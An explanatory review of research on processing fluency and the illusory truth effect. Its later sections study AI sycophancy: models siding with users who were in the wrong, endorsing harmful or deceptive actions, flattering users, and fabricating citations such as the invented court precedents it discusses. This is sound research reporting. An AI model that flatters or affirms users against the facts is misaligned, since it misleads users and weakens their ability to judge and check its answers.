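The most common reason the Australians who kept election diaries rejected a claim was that it contradicted what they already knew or had experienced. But people can struggle to tell knowledge from familiarity. A figure may seem familiar because a reader learned it from a good source, or because they scrolled past it the day before. Psychologists call the feeling that something is easy to read or understand "processing fluency", and people tend to judge claims that feel easy as more likely to be true.

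Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, list clear print, quick recall and ideas already fresh in a person's mind as sources of that ease. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, describe experiments in which colour and rhyme affected belief, though neither has any bearing on whether a statement is true. People were more likely to believe a statement about a Chilean city when the colour of the print made it easy to read, and more likely to believe "woes unite foes" than a version that didn't rhyme.

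### When ease is a sensible cue

Treating ease as a sign of truth is often reasonable. A claim may feel easy because it is coherent, fits what the reader knows or is something the reader has heard before. Mikell and Powell point out that people generally try to say true things, so having heard a claim is some reason to believe it. A reviewer makes a similar point in the *Peer Review File* of a 2026 meta-analysis on repetition, and adds that people go wrong because they don't notice where the ease comes from. For example, when a readable font makes an argument easy to read, they may think the argument is coherent.

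Suppose that half the statements a reader meets are true and half are fabricated, and that 70% of the true ones read smoothly, compared with 35% of the fabricated ones. Out of 200 statements, 70 true ones and 35 fabricated ones read smoothly, so a smooth statement has a 67% chance of being true (70 in 105). Of the 95 that read awkwardly, only 30 (32%) are true, so smoothness is a useful clue to truth in this example.

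If writers polish the fabrications until 70% of them read smoothly too, a smooth statement has only a 50% chance of being true. Readers can then no longer use smoothness to judge whether a statement is true, but reading feels the same as before, so a reader who keeps to the old rule will still put the chance at 67%. Readers of AI answers may face this problem, since chatbots write polished prose whether or not their facts are right.

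The example also shows how ease can affect discernment. A reader who accepts every smooth statement and rejects the rest has a d′ of about 0.91 in the first case and zero in the second, using the same method in both.

### Print that is hard to read

If ease makes people less careful, they should notice more errors when a text is harder to read. Song and Schwarz tested this with a trick question: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know the Ark was Noah's.

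The leading explanation is that people first check roughly whether a question fits what they know, and look closely only if something seems off. Moses passes the first check because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God. People notice the error if the question names Nixon instead. An invented citation that attaches a real researcher's name to a plausible title in the right field may go unnoticed the same way.

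In the first experiment, 32 students answered the Moses question and an ordinary one about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. Half or so read the questions in clear black type, and the others in a grey script font. The instructions warned everyone that some questions might have no correct answer if taken literally, and told them to write "can't say" for those. The second experiment, with 60 students, replaced Moses with a question about what swallowed Joshua. (In the Bible it was Jonah.)

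| Answers in Song and Schwarz's experiments | Easy print | Hard print |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: fooled by the Moses question | 88% | 53% |
| Experiment 1: noticed the error | 6% | 40% |
| Experiment 1: correctly named Switzerland | 88% | 53% |
| Experiment 2: fooled by the Joshua question | 47% | 23% |
| Experiment 2: noticed the error | 23% | 40% |
| Experiment 2: correctly named Switzerland | 63% | 50% |

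Hard-to-read print helped people with the trick questions but hurt them on the ordinary Swiss question. It seems to have made them less willing to trust their first answer, whether right or wrong. It did not lead them to report errors that weren't there, since nobody in the first experiment wrote "can't say" about the Swiss question. In the second experiment, only the drop in the share of people fooled was statistically significant, but the other differences were significant when Song and Schwarz combined the two experiments.

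These samples were very small. In *Replication of Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Monteiro (2024) reports a student project that repeated the first experiment online with 52 people and added a check that they knew the Bible story. The trick question fooled 92% of those who read easy print and 69% of those who read hard print (p = 0.04). Seven of the 26 people with hard print showed some sign of noticing the error, compared with one of the 25 with easy print. Performance on the Swiss question did not differ reliably between the groups. The project therefore supports the finding that hard print helps people catch the trick question, but not the finding that it makes them do worse on the Swiss question. The evidence on both points is weak because so few people took part.

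Larger studies cast doubt on the broader idea that hard-to-read print makes people think more analytically. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015) pooled an original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many problems people solved, although the hard-to-read print slowed them a little. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a register of replications, records a similar failure to replicate a benefit for logic puzzles. The original study found a benefit of 0.64 standard deviations, while the large replication project Many Labs 2 found −0.03.

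Noticing a wrong name is a different task from solving a logic puzzle, so these failures don't directly refute Song and Schwarz. But they do weaken the explanation, and there is little reason to expect a hard-to-read font to protect readers from fabrications.

### Photographs that decorate a claim

Ease may also explain why decorative photos can make claims more convincing. Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, describe experiments in which Newman and colleagues showed people trivia statements such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches". Some statements came with a photo of their subject that gave no evidence for the claim, such as a picture of macadamia nuts. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it came with a photo. Newman and colleagues suggest that a photo brings related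 ideas to mind, which makes the statement feel easier to understand.

The effect of adding a photo is small, averaging 0.23 standard deviations in a set of experiments that Newman and colleagues pooled. It appears only when the photo relates to the claim and each person sees some claims with photos and some without, which suggests that what matters is how easy a claim is to process compared with others the reader has just seen. Other researchers found the effect for positive claims but not for negative ones. A stock photo of a smiling patient might therefore add more credibility to an invented statistic about a cure than a photo of a hospital corridor would add to one about infections.

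In their first experiment, Nadarevic and colleagues asked 87 Norwegian students to rate 60 statements about subjects such as health and politics, and found no effect of photos on belief. They also found no effect when they tested simulated social media posts. However, they chose their minimum sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could easily have missed one as small as 0.23.

Evidence is also mixed on whether scientific-looking pictures make claims more believable. One study found that brain images made the reasoning in neuroscience articles seem sounder, but a large replication found little or no such effect. This evidence suggests that a decorative picture makes a fabricated claim at most slightly more believable.

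### The repetition experiment

Repetition has a larger and more dependable effect than fonts or photographs. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have read or heard it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) describe the usual experiment in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. People first read or hear a list of statements, usually trivia that few of them would know. Minutes, weeks or months later, they judge the truth of a second list, about half of which is repeated from the first. The effect is the difference between their average ratings of repeated and new statements.

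Researchers usually give different people different statements in the first list, so the repeated statements are not more plausible in themselves than the new ones. The effect of repetition has appeared even with meaningless statements, such as "A ma is bigger than an omp".

The most comprehensive estimate comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), which combined 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for bias, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), about a third of the average gap that Pfänder and Altay found between ratings of true and false news.

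The correction was needed because small studies in this field tend to report large effects and few report weak or negative ones, which suggests that some such results were never published. Ye and colleagues estimated what a very precise study would find. They warn that this method is less accurate when results vary as widely as these do.

Repetition clearly has an effect, but 0.37 is only a rough estimate of its size, partly because many papers left out figures needed to calculate it, including 136 of the standard deviations. Ye and colleagues filled the gaps with values from other studies, and the overall effect ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on which values they used. Henderson and colleagues had abandoned their own planned meta-analysis because they concluded that such gaps in the published reports made a valid one impossible.

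Repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.46 and in false ones by 0.33, but the difference was not reliable. In signal detection terms, people seem to lower their threshold for accepting statements they have encountered before, without becoming clearly worse at telling true from false. The effect was much smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for trivia and similar statements (0.41). Ye and colleagues suggest that the headlines were often less ambiguous, and that people may be warier of anything that looks like a social media post.

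### What happens at the first encounter

The effect of repetition depends heavily on what people do and see when they first encounter a statement. The table gives the average effect for each kind of first encounter, unadjusted for other differences between the studies.

| First encounter, from Ye and colleagues | Effect of repetition (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
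| People did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| People only read or listened | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| A cue suggested that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |
| No cue | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| A cue suggested that the statement was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
| The statement appeared for 5 seconds or less | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.52 |
| The statement appeared for more than 5 seconds | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.63 |
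| People read at their own pace | 0.34 | 0.26 to 0.43 |

If people judged a statement's truth when they first saw it, repeating it later had little or no effect on how true it seemed. A general warning that some statements might be false made no reliable difference to the effect of repetition, although such a warning may add little when people are already judging truth.

Cues that a statement was false reversed the effect, so that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. The cues included phrases such as "it is unlikely that", unreliable sources and corrections after reading. Plain labels alone had no reliable effect (0.04), while corrections that came later had a very large one (−1.12). But these figures rest on only five and seven results, respectively, so more data could change the ranking.

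Longer exposure was associated with a larger effect, which is surprising if more time gives people more chance to spot problems. Extra time may instead help people remember a statement. Ye and colleagues treat this finding cautiously because it weakened when they filled in missing data differently, and they know of no experiment that isolated reading time at the first encounter.

Ye and colleagues use "valence" to mean whether a cue marks a statement as true or false. Elsewhere in psychology the word usually means how pleasant or unpleasant something is, so a reader could think the result is about emotion. Ye and colleagues did not record how emotional the statements were, so their analysis does not show whether repetition affects moving content more or less than dull trivia.

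### Ease or connections in memory

The main explanation for the effect is that repetition makes a statement easier to process and people take this ease as a sign of truth. Ye and colleagues cite a supporting experiment in which people who learned to associate ease with falsehood rated repeated statements as less true than new ones.

According to a newer explanation, the referential theory, a statement seems true if it brings to mind many related ideas from memory and those ideas fit together. Reading "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" links lithium with lightness and metals, so the ideas fit together better the next time someone reads the sentence. Ease still matters in this account, but it comes from these links.

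The two explanations make different predictions about statements that contradict what a person has read before. If only ease matters, someone who has read that lithium is the lightest metal should find it easier to believe that lithium is the heaviest, because most of the words are familiar. If the links matter, the second statement should seem less true. Mikell and Powell describe an experiment with 89 people by Unkelbach and Rom, the psychologists who proposed the referential theory. People responded faster to contradictions of earlier statements than to new statements, but rated the contradictions as less true. Nadarevic and colleagues likewise found that people trusted a statement less if they had already read one that conflicted with it.

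In three experiments with 1,020 people, Mikell and Powell tested whether reading a false statement also affects belief in its implications. Some participants read the false statement "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986". Later, they might have to judge whether the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003. Columbia did break up, but someone who believes the first statement has reason to doubt that. Reading such statements shifted participants' ratings of what the statements implied, even though participants knew that some of what they first read could be false. Mikell and Powell conclude that exposure can change what people believe, as well as how familiar a sentence feels.

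This would make an early fabrication more harmful. Someone who reads an invented statistic may later believe it more readily and doubt a genuine statistic that conflicts with it.

Both explanations may be partly right. In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) used the speed of people's answers to separate stages of the decision. In an experiment with 75 people, repetition shortened the time they needed to take in a statement, made them build up evidence for an answer faster and biased them towards answering "true" from the start. All three effects were weaker after a week than after ten minutes. In a second experiment, people read a question before seeing a possible answer, and the bias towards "true" remained.

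### Whether knowledge protects people

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the right answer. They tested statements that contradict common knowledge, such as the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, and checked what each participant knew. Researchers had long assumed that repetition affects only statements whose truth people don't know.

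To explain this, they compared two models of how people judge a statement. In one, people consult their feeling of ease first, and search their memory only if the statement does not feel easy. In the other, they search their memory first and fall back on ease only if they find nothing. Let F be the chance that ease leads someone to answer "true", K the chance that they retrieve the relevant knowledge and G the chance that they guess "true" if they have nothing else to go on. The chance that they call a false statement true is then

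ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Suppose 90% of people can recognise a claim as false (K), people who guess call it true half the time (G), and repetition raises the chance of relying on ease (F) from 20% to 30%. If people rely on ease before checking their knowledge, the share fooled rises from 24% to about 34%. If they check their knowledge first, it rises only from 6% to 6.5%. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted their data better.

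*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) argues that the comparison was unfair to the other model. Many combinations of F and G give the same value for the expression in square brackets, so the data could not determine either one. The original model also assumed that people can use their knowledge against a false statement as easily as in support of a true one. After the researchers corrected both problems, the two models did about equally well on seven existing data sets.

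The researchers then ran an experiment to distinguish between the models. They had 198 people judge true statements, plausible falsehoods and highly implausible ones. Repetition raised "true" answers by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted this pattern well, but the ease-first model did not.

Their second experiment gave less clear results. They gave 126 people in Germany either a helpful hint or an irrelevant fact before each statement. For example, a hint that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't helped people judge which one has no engine. The helpful hints made people much more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again came closer to the data, but neither model passed the test of fit.

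Knowledge therefore probably takes priority when it is strong and comes to mind at once, but it doesn't remove the effect completely. Even in the experiment that most favoured knowledge, repetition made highly implausible falsehoods slightly more believable. This dispute matters less for most fabricated evidence. Many people know which ocean is the largest and can check a false claim against that knowledge. A reader can doubt an invented survey result because it seems unlikely, but has no correct result in memory to compare it with.

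### Judging accuracy while reading

People's reasons for reading also affect whether they use what they know. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, tested this with claims about products from made-up brands, so nobody could know whether the claims were true. Labels presented some claims as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies, and the rest had no source.

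In the first experiment, 527 people read 60 of these claims and later rated them along with 60 new ones. They rated the repeated claims as truer whether advertising made up 20% or 60% of the claims they had read, even though a reader who sees a lot of advertising has good reason to be wary of what seems familiar. In the second experiment, people judged whether each claim was true when they first saw it, and later rated repeated and new claims as equally true.

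Calvillo and Smelter (2020) found the same with news headlines in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*. These results help explain why campaigners against misinformation prompt people to think about accuracy, but the protection may be brief. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which it appeared when the second judgment came soon after the first but was gone after about two days.

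The protection also covers only the extra belief that comes from repetition. Bell and colleagues' participants could not look anything up, and judging the claims at first did not teach them which were true.

### Repeated claims that clash with a reader's politics

Familiarity and political agreement can both make a false claim easier to believe. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand tested whether repetition works only on claims that people already like, using false headlines in the format of Facebook posts. Seeing a headline once made it seem more accurate the next time, even when it clashed with the reader's politics. According to *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, the effect persisted when the headline was labelled as disputed by fact-checkers.

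Nieman Lab's *Repetition makes climate misinformation feel more true* (2024) describes a study in which a single repetition made false claims seem truer, even to people who supported climate science. So the effect does not depend on wanting to believe the claim. But a claim that seems a little truer than before may still seem false, and these results don't mean that repetition persuaded people to stop supporting climate science.

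Outside experiments, people tend to choose sources that share their politics, so they will probably see fabrications that support their views more often than ones that challenge them. Claims that fit what a reader already believes may also feel easier to read, even the first time.

Attributing a claim to an untrustworthy source only partly protects people from believing it. Nadarevic and colleagues found that people believed statements from credible sources more, but repetition increased belief whatever the source. They also describe an experiment in which people read marketing claims attributed either to a trustworthy source, such as a consumer report, or to an untrustworthy one, such as a television commercial. Fifteen minutes later, people who had forgotten the source rated claims from untrustworthy sources as truer than new claims. But repetition can backfire. Bell and colleagues cite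 research in which people who saw the same advertising message too often began to recognise it as an attempt to persuade them.

### Repetition and moral condemnation

Repetition can also make people more lenient about claims they know are false. Effron and Raj (2019), in *Misinformation and Morality*, showed people fabricated headlines and asked how unethical it would be to publish them. In four experiments and a pilot study with 2,587 participants in total, people judged publishing a headline to be less unethical if they had seen it before, even when it was clearly labeled as false and they did not believe it.

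According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Fake News Feels Less Immoral to Share When We've Seen It Before*, participants also said how likely they would be to "like" or share the headline, or to block or unfollow whoever posted it. Those who found a headline less unethical were more inclined to show approval of it online. In one experiment, people were also more likely to share repeated headlines than new ones.

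Effron and Raj suggest that a repeated headline may feel intuitively true even to someone who knows it is false, and so seem less wrong to spread. This explanation is speculative, but they could rule out some alternatives because the result held when they controlled for how likeable and popular participants thought the headline was.

Fading emotion may be another reason. Effron and Brady, whose research Lewis (2025) summarises in *Normalizing*, argue that repeatedly hearing viral news of wrongdoing dulls people's emotional response to it, which can soften their moral judgment. If so, repetition might also weaken the suspicion that lurid wording arouses, but researchers would need to test this directly because suspicion differs from moral judgment.

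Orchinik and colleagues (2025) replicated the main finding in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*. Using a larger and more recent set of false headlines, they again found that repetition reduced condemnation. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data, so publication did not depend on a positive result. FORRT's *Misinformation and Morality* lists it as the only replication on record.

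A person who recognises an invented quotation may therefore still let it pass, or even share it, after seeing it several times.

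## Whether people check AI answers less when the answers agree with them

Chatbots often repeat users' views back to them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes or did, even when the user is wrong. If people examine welcome evidence less closely, they should be especially likely to miss an invented source in a sycophantic answer. Experiments show that people trust agreeable answers more and decide faster after receiving them, but very few have recorded whether people check the answers.

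### Agreement, approval and praise

Suppose a user writes, "I told my sister to stop eating eggs because they cause diabetes." A sycophantic model might agree that eggs cause diabetes, approve of the user's advice, or praise the user for being caring. Of these, the user could look up only the claim about eggs, so an invented study would matter most in support of that claim.

An AI answer can also disagree with a user while approving of what they did. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you".

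Researchers have used the word "sycophancy" for several behaviors. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies of models that agreed with false claims, endorsed users' actions in personal conflicts, supported their political views or failed to question how they described a situation. A result about one of these behaviors may not apply to the others.

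### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models answered 3,027 requests for advice that people had also answered, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all 2,000 posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful, deceptive or illegal actions.

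The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes it as an average across the advice questions and the Reddit posts. People approved of 39% of the actions in the advice questions but, by design, none of those in the Reddit posts, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

The rates for advice and harmful actions also leave out replies that took no clear position. The median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, but models still approved more often than people when the researchers counted the remaining replies in other ways. The researchers tested models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so the percentages may not hold for current models.

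The researchers then tested how such approval affects people. In two experiments, a total of 1,605 people imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the poster's actions. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how ratings differed between people with the approving AI and those with the disapproving one.

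| Rating | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Wish to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |

The other 801 people, who also read about imagined disputes, were 43% more convinced that they were right and 21% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, half of those with the approving AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those with the disapproving one.

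Every comparison is between an AI that approved and one that disapproved, so people may have trusted the approving AI more because it pleased them, or the disapproving one less because it annoyed them. The saliva test, which compared good and bad news, has the same problem. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

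These experiments measured trust and intentions, not whether participants checked the AI's answers. A reply about a quarrel with a relative contains little that anyone could look up, so a participant who wanted to test it would have had to ask another person. The experiments can't show whether someone who trusts an AI 8% more checks it less, or by how much.

Approval may not have made people more suspicious of the AI. According to Stanford University, participants were equally likely to describe the approving and the disapproving AI as objective. The approving models rarely told users directly that they were right, and usually expressed approval in neutral, academic language. When one user asked about pretending to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the model called his actions "unconventional" and credited him with a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

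### Open flattery and quiet agreement

Neutral language may be part of why people don't notice. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested agreement and praise separately, using a chatbot that discussed driverless cars with 224 Americans. The chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then gave some people only arguments for their side and continued to give others both sides. The researchers also varied whether it complimented people ("That's an excellent point!") or kept a neutral, professional tone.

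Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale. Low scores meant it came across as artificial, insincere or pretending in order to please.

| Tone | Chatbot took the user's side | Chatbot stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| With compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Without compliments | 4.09 | 3.71 |

A chatbot that agreed with people therefore seemed less genuine than a balanced one when it also complimented them, and more genuine when it didn't. Twenty-six people who received both agreement and compliments wrote sceptical comments, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". A man whose chatbot agreed without complimenting him noticed the agreement but thought it was because he was making good points.

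This resembles Phillips and colleagues' finding that readers doubted claims more when they were worded emotionally than when they were worded plainly. It also fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that an AI's approval raised trust in its integrity less when the reply sounded warm and human than when it sounded like a machine. However, tone made no difference to how much approval convinced people that they were right.

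Sun and Wang's result is fragile, however. The interaction was small (p = 0.033), and participants barely noticed the compliments, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. The researchers also inferred the effect on trust indirectly, from a statistical model in which authenticity leads to trust. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) adds that the chatbot's changes of opinion were much less noticeable without compliments, but the paper doesn't report how noticeable they were in each group.

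The study came closest to measuring scrutiny when it asked participants to rate statements such as "I found myself looking for flaws in the way information was presented", along with how irritated they felt. The combined score was lower when the chatbot took their side (2.09 versus 2.75), and compliments didn't reliably change it. Sun and Wang didn't report the item about flaws separately, so the lower score may mostly reflect less irritation.

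Some users treat constant agreement as a warning. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students how they recognise information a model has invented. One sign they mentioned was a model that "agrees with everything you say". But when students described using their own judgment, they most often mentioned answers that seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. A fabrication that supports what a student already thinks is unlikely to seem that way.

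### When the advice matches a first guess

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) timed people's decisions after an AI agreed or disagreed with them. The 81 participants each read eight descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. A synthetic voice, presented as an AI, then recommended either the same diagnosis or a different one, and participants chose again.

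| After the recommendation | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who changed their diagnosis | 1.2% of trials | 45.7% of trials |
| Average change in confidence (seven-point scale) | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Estimated time to decide | 2.6 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

It made no difference whether the voice sounded human or mechanical.

Participants decided faster when the AI agreed with them, much as people in the saliva test stopped sooner when they liked the result. But they may have been faster because they only had to choose the same option again, whereas disagreement gave them two diagnoses to compare. Every second choice followed a recommendation, so there were no unaided second choices to show whether agreement cut people's thinking short. Participants also had no source to consult, and the researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment can't show whether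 agreement made people worse at spotting bad advice.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the confidence ratings as evidence of confirmation bias because agreement raised confidence far more than disagreement lowered it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the average change after disagreement, −0.09 points, combines 176 trials in which people kept their diagnosis and lost 0.36 points of confidence with 148 in which they switched and gained 0.24. When people switched, their final rating referred to the new diagnosis. Their confidence in the original one must have fallen, or they would not have abandoned it.

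The patient was fictional, so the participants also had no reason to want one diagnosis over another. The AI agreed with their first guess, not with their values or hopes, so the result shows the effect of agreement when people have little or no motive to favor an answer.

Feeling surer after a second opinion agrees is often sensible, as long as the adviser would probably have disagreed with a mistake. For example, a user might be 60% sure of something. If an AI agrees with 90% of correct beliefs and 20% of incorrect ones, its agreement multiplies the user's odds of being right by 4.5, and the user should now be about 87% sure. If a sycophantic AI agrees with 95% of correct beliefs and 70% of incorrect ones, its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.36, and the user should be about 67% sure. A user who can't tell which kind of AI they are using may mistake the sycophantic one for the other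 and decide not to check further. In the diagnosis experiment, the AI's agreement carried no information, because the researchers had scripted it to agree in half the trials whatever the participant chose.

Agreement from an AI seems to strengthen people's existing views, though it can't move them as far as disagreement can. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 Americans rate factual claims and opinions on a 100-point slider before and after reading an AI's reply. People became surer of a view the AI shared in 28.7% of trials and switched to the AI's side in 21.0%. When people thought the AI agreed with them, their ratings moved about 25 points less towards its position than when they thought it disagreed. They were already on that side, so they had less room to move. Yet they felt the AI had influenced them about 4 points more.

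These figures for agreement are correlations, because they depend on what participants thought the AI's position was, and participants misread it in almost 10% of trials. Wu and colleagues did vary how much detail a reply contained, and replies with more facts, statistics and named sources moved beliefs about 4 points further, although participants were judging the replies as given. An invented source might persuade people as much as a real one, but the researchers varied the sources together with the other details, so they can't say how much the sources contributed.

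A user who does try to test an idea may get a misleading result if a sycophantic model helps with the test. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a rule about numbers. They did worse, and became more confident, when the AI gave them examples that fitted their guess than when they saw random examples that fitted the true rule. A standard GPT model had much the same effect as one set up to confirm people's guesses. The paper calls the result "a false sense of verification", and retesting the saliva strip had the same flaw.

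Students seem to take this risk fairly often. Shoufan and Esmaeil collected comments about checking answers, and 30% of these described going back to the same model, for example to ask for its source or how confident it was. The other 70% described using something else, such as lecture slides or a textbook.

### Whether users open the sources

To measure checking more directly, researchers have to record what people do. Blanchard and colleagues classify 18 studies of how people use AI answers that may be wrong. All 18 examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined suspicion. Even those studies often tried to prompt suspicion or checking without measuring it directly. For instance, if people rely less on a wrong answer after a warning, researchers may infer that the warning made people suspicious, but it might instead have made them dislike the chatbot.

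None of the studies varied the category of content, such as medical advice, policy terms or citations. Some used only medical questions, so they can't show whether people check medical answers more than other answers. Agreement with the user is separate from content category, and the review doesn't list it among its cues either.

The review shows why researchers should measure suspicion and reliance separately. In one experiment it describes, warning people about AI misinformation in advance lowered their general trust in AI but did not reliably reduce the influence of a particular false claim. In another, researchers planted plausible errors in a model's answers and logged what 77 people did during quizzes, article summaries and trip planning. Those who relied most on the model often copied whole paragraphs and sometimes accepted an error even after hesitating over it, so they may have been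 suspicious without checking.

People seldom look at the sources that chatbots cite. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high even with chatbots whose references were less accurate. The researchers did not vary whether the answers agreed with users, so people may ignore references just as often when they disagree with an answer.

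Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) ran the experiment closest to this question, reported in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. For the man-eater question, the correct answer was a tigress, but the chatbot sometimes answered with the Anopheles mosquito. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, and others had a warm one that used emojis and began every answer with "Amazing question!" Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

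Whether participants checked depended mainly on the person and much less on the answer. Some checked every time and others never did, and their general trust in chatbots was one of the main influences. Cheng and colleagues found that approval increases trust, which suggests one way sycophancy might reduce checking. But Yazan and colleagues asked about trust only after the task, so participants' experience of the chatbot, or of checking it, could have affected how much trust they reported.

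The warm chatbot made people more likely to accept its wrong answers, but perhaps not by making them check less, since the main result implies that warmth had little effect on checking. The evidence on tone is mixed, though. Blanchard and colleagues' review also includes an experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin which, according to its title, found that polite AI reduces susceptibility to invented information.

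When participants did look elsewhere, they almost never used the links in the chatbot's answer, which made up only 1% of the pages they visited, excluding other AI tools. Someone who confirms a fact on another site without opening the cited source can miss an invented citation. However, the experiment contained no fake sources, because Yazan and colleagues made sure that every link in the prepared answers worked. Participants also had little reason to hope for one answer over another, so the study tests the effect of a pleasant tone rather than a conclusion they wanted to hear.

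### Invented citations in court

Lawyers who file invented precedents seem to be an example of people failing to check an answer that helps them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal court sanctioned lawyers over citations that an AI had fabricated. The next year, in *Zhang v. Chen*, a court in British Columbia ordered a lawyer to pay costs and review all her files after she submitted citations that ChatGPT had invented in a child custody dispute. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that by May 2026 listed 1,434 cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations. They note that courts have treated the false citations as failures of professional checking rather than excusing them as mistakes by the tool.

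Invented precedents in court filings usually help the side that filed them, but this is weak evidence that lawyers check helpful cases less carefully. Lawyers ask for cases that support their clients and mostly cite those, so most invented citations in filings would be helpful even if lawyers checked all cases equally carefully. A lawyer who got an invented case that hurt the client might leave it out without checking it. We also can't tell from the database how many invented citations lawyers caught before filing.

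Time pressure and trust in the tool explain the failures at least as well. A lawyer with a filing due at midnight may not check any of the cases, whichever side they favour, and a lawyer who thinks ChatGPT works like a legal database may see no need to check. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a study in which people given 25 seconds disagreed with an AI's wrong predictions more often than people given 10 seconds. They also cite a study in which pathologists' mistaken estimates became more entrenched when an AI repeated them. Time pressure weakened that effect, so it may make people rely on AI without making them especially lenient towards answers they agree with.

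### An experiment that would test it

An experiment to separate these explanations would have to vary whether an AI's answer fits the reader's values, include a fabricated source, and record whether the reader opens or tests that source. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to do all three, though research on chatbots is growing quickly enough that one may exist.

Researchers could recruit people with known views on a topic such as rent control and ask them to write a short briefing with a chatbot's help, without drawing attention to accuracy. The chatbot's answer would randomly support rent control, oppose it or reach no conclusion. Every version would have the same tone and length, contain no compliments, and cite two real studies and two invented ones. The links for the invented studies would open real but unrelated papers, as many invented DOIs do.

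The researchers would log which sources people opened, how long they spent on them, whether they searched elsewhere and which studies they used in the briefing. Afterwards they would ask people whether anything had seemed wrong. They could then measure suspicion, checking and reliance separately.

The version with no conclusion would provide the comparison missing from Cheng and colleagues' experiments and the diagnosis study. The made-up results below show why this comparison matters.

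| Invented sources opened | Congenial answer | No conclusion | Uncongenial answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 8% | 12% | 12% | Agreement reduces checking |
| Result B | 12% | 12% | 18% | Disagreement prompts checking |
| Result C | 12% | 12% | 12% | Agreement makes no difference to checking |

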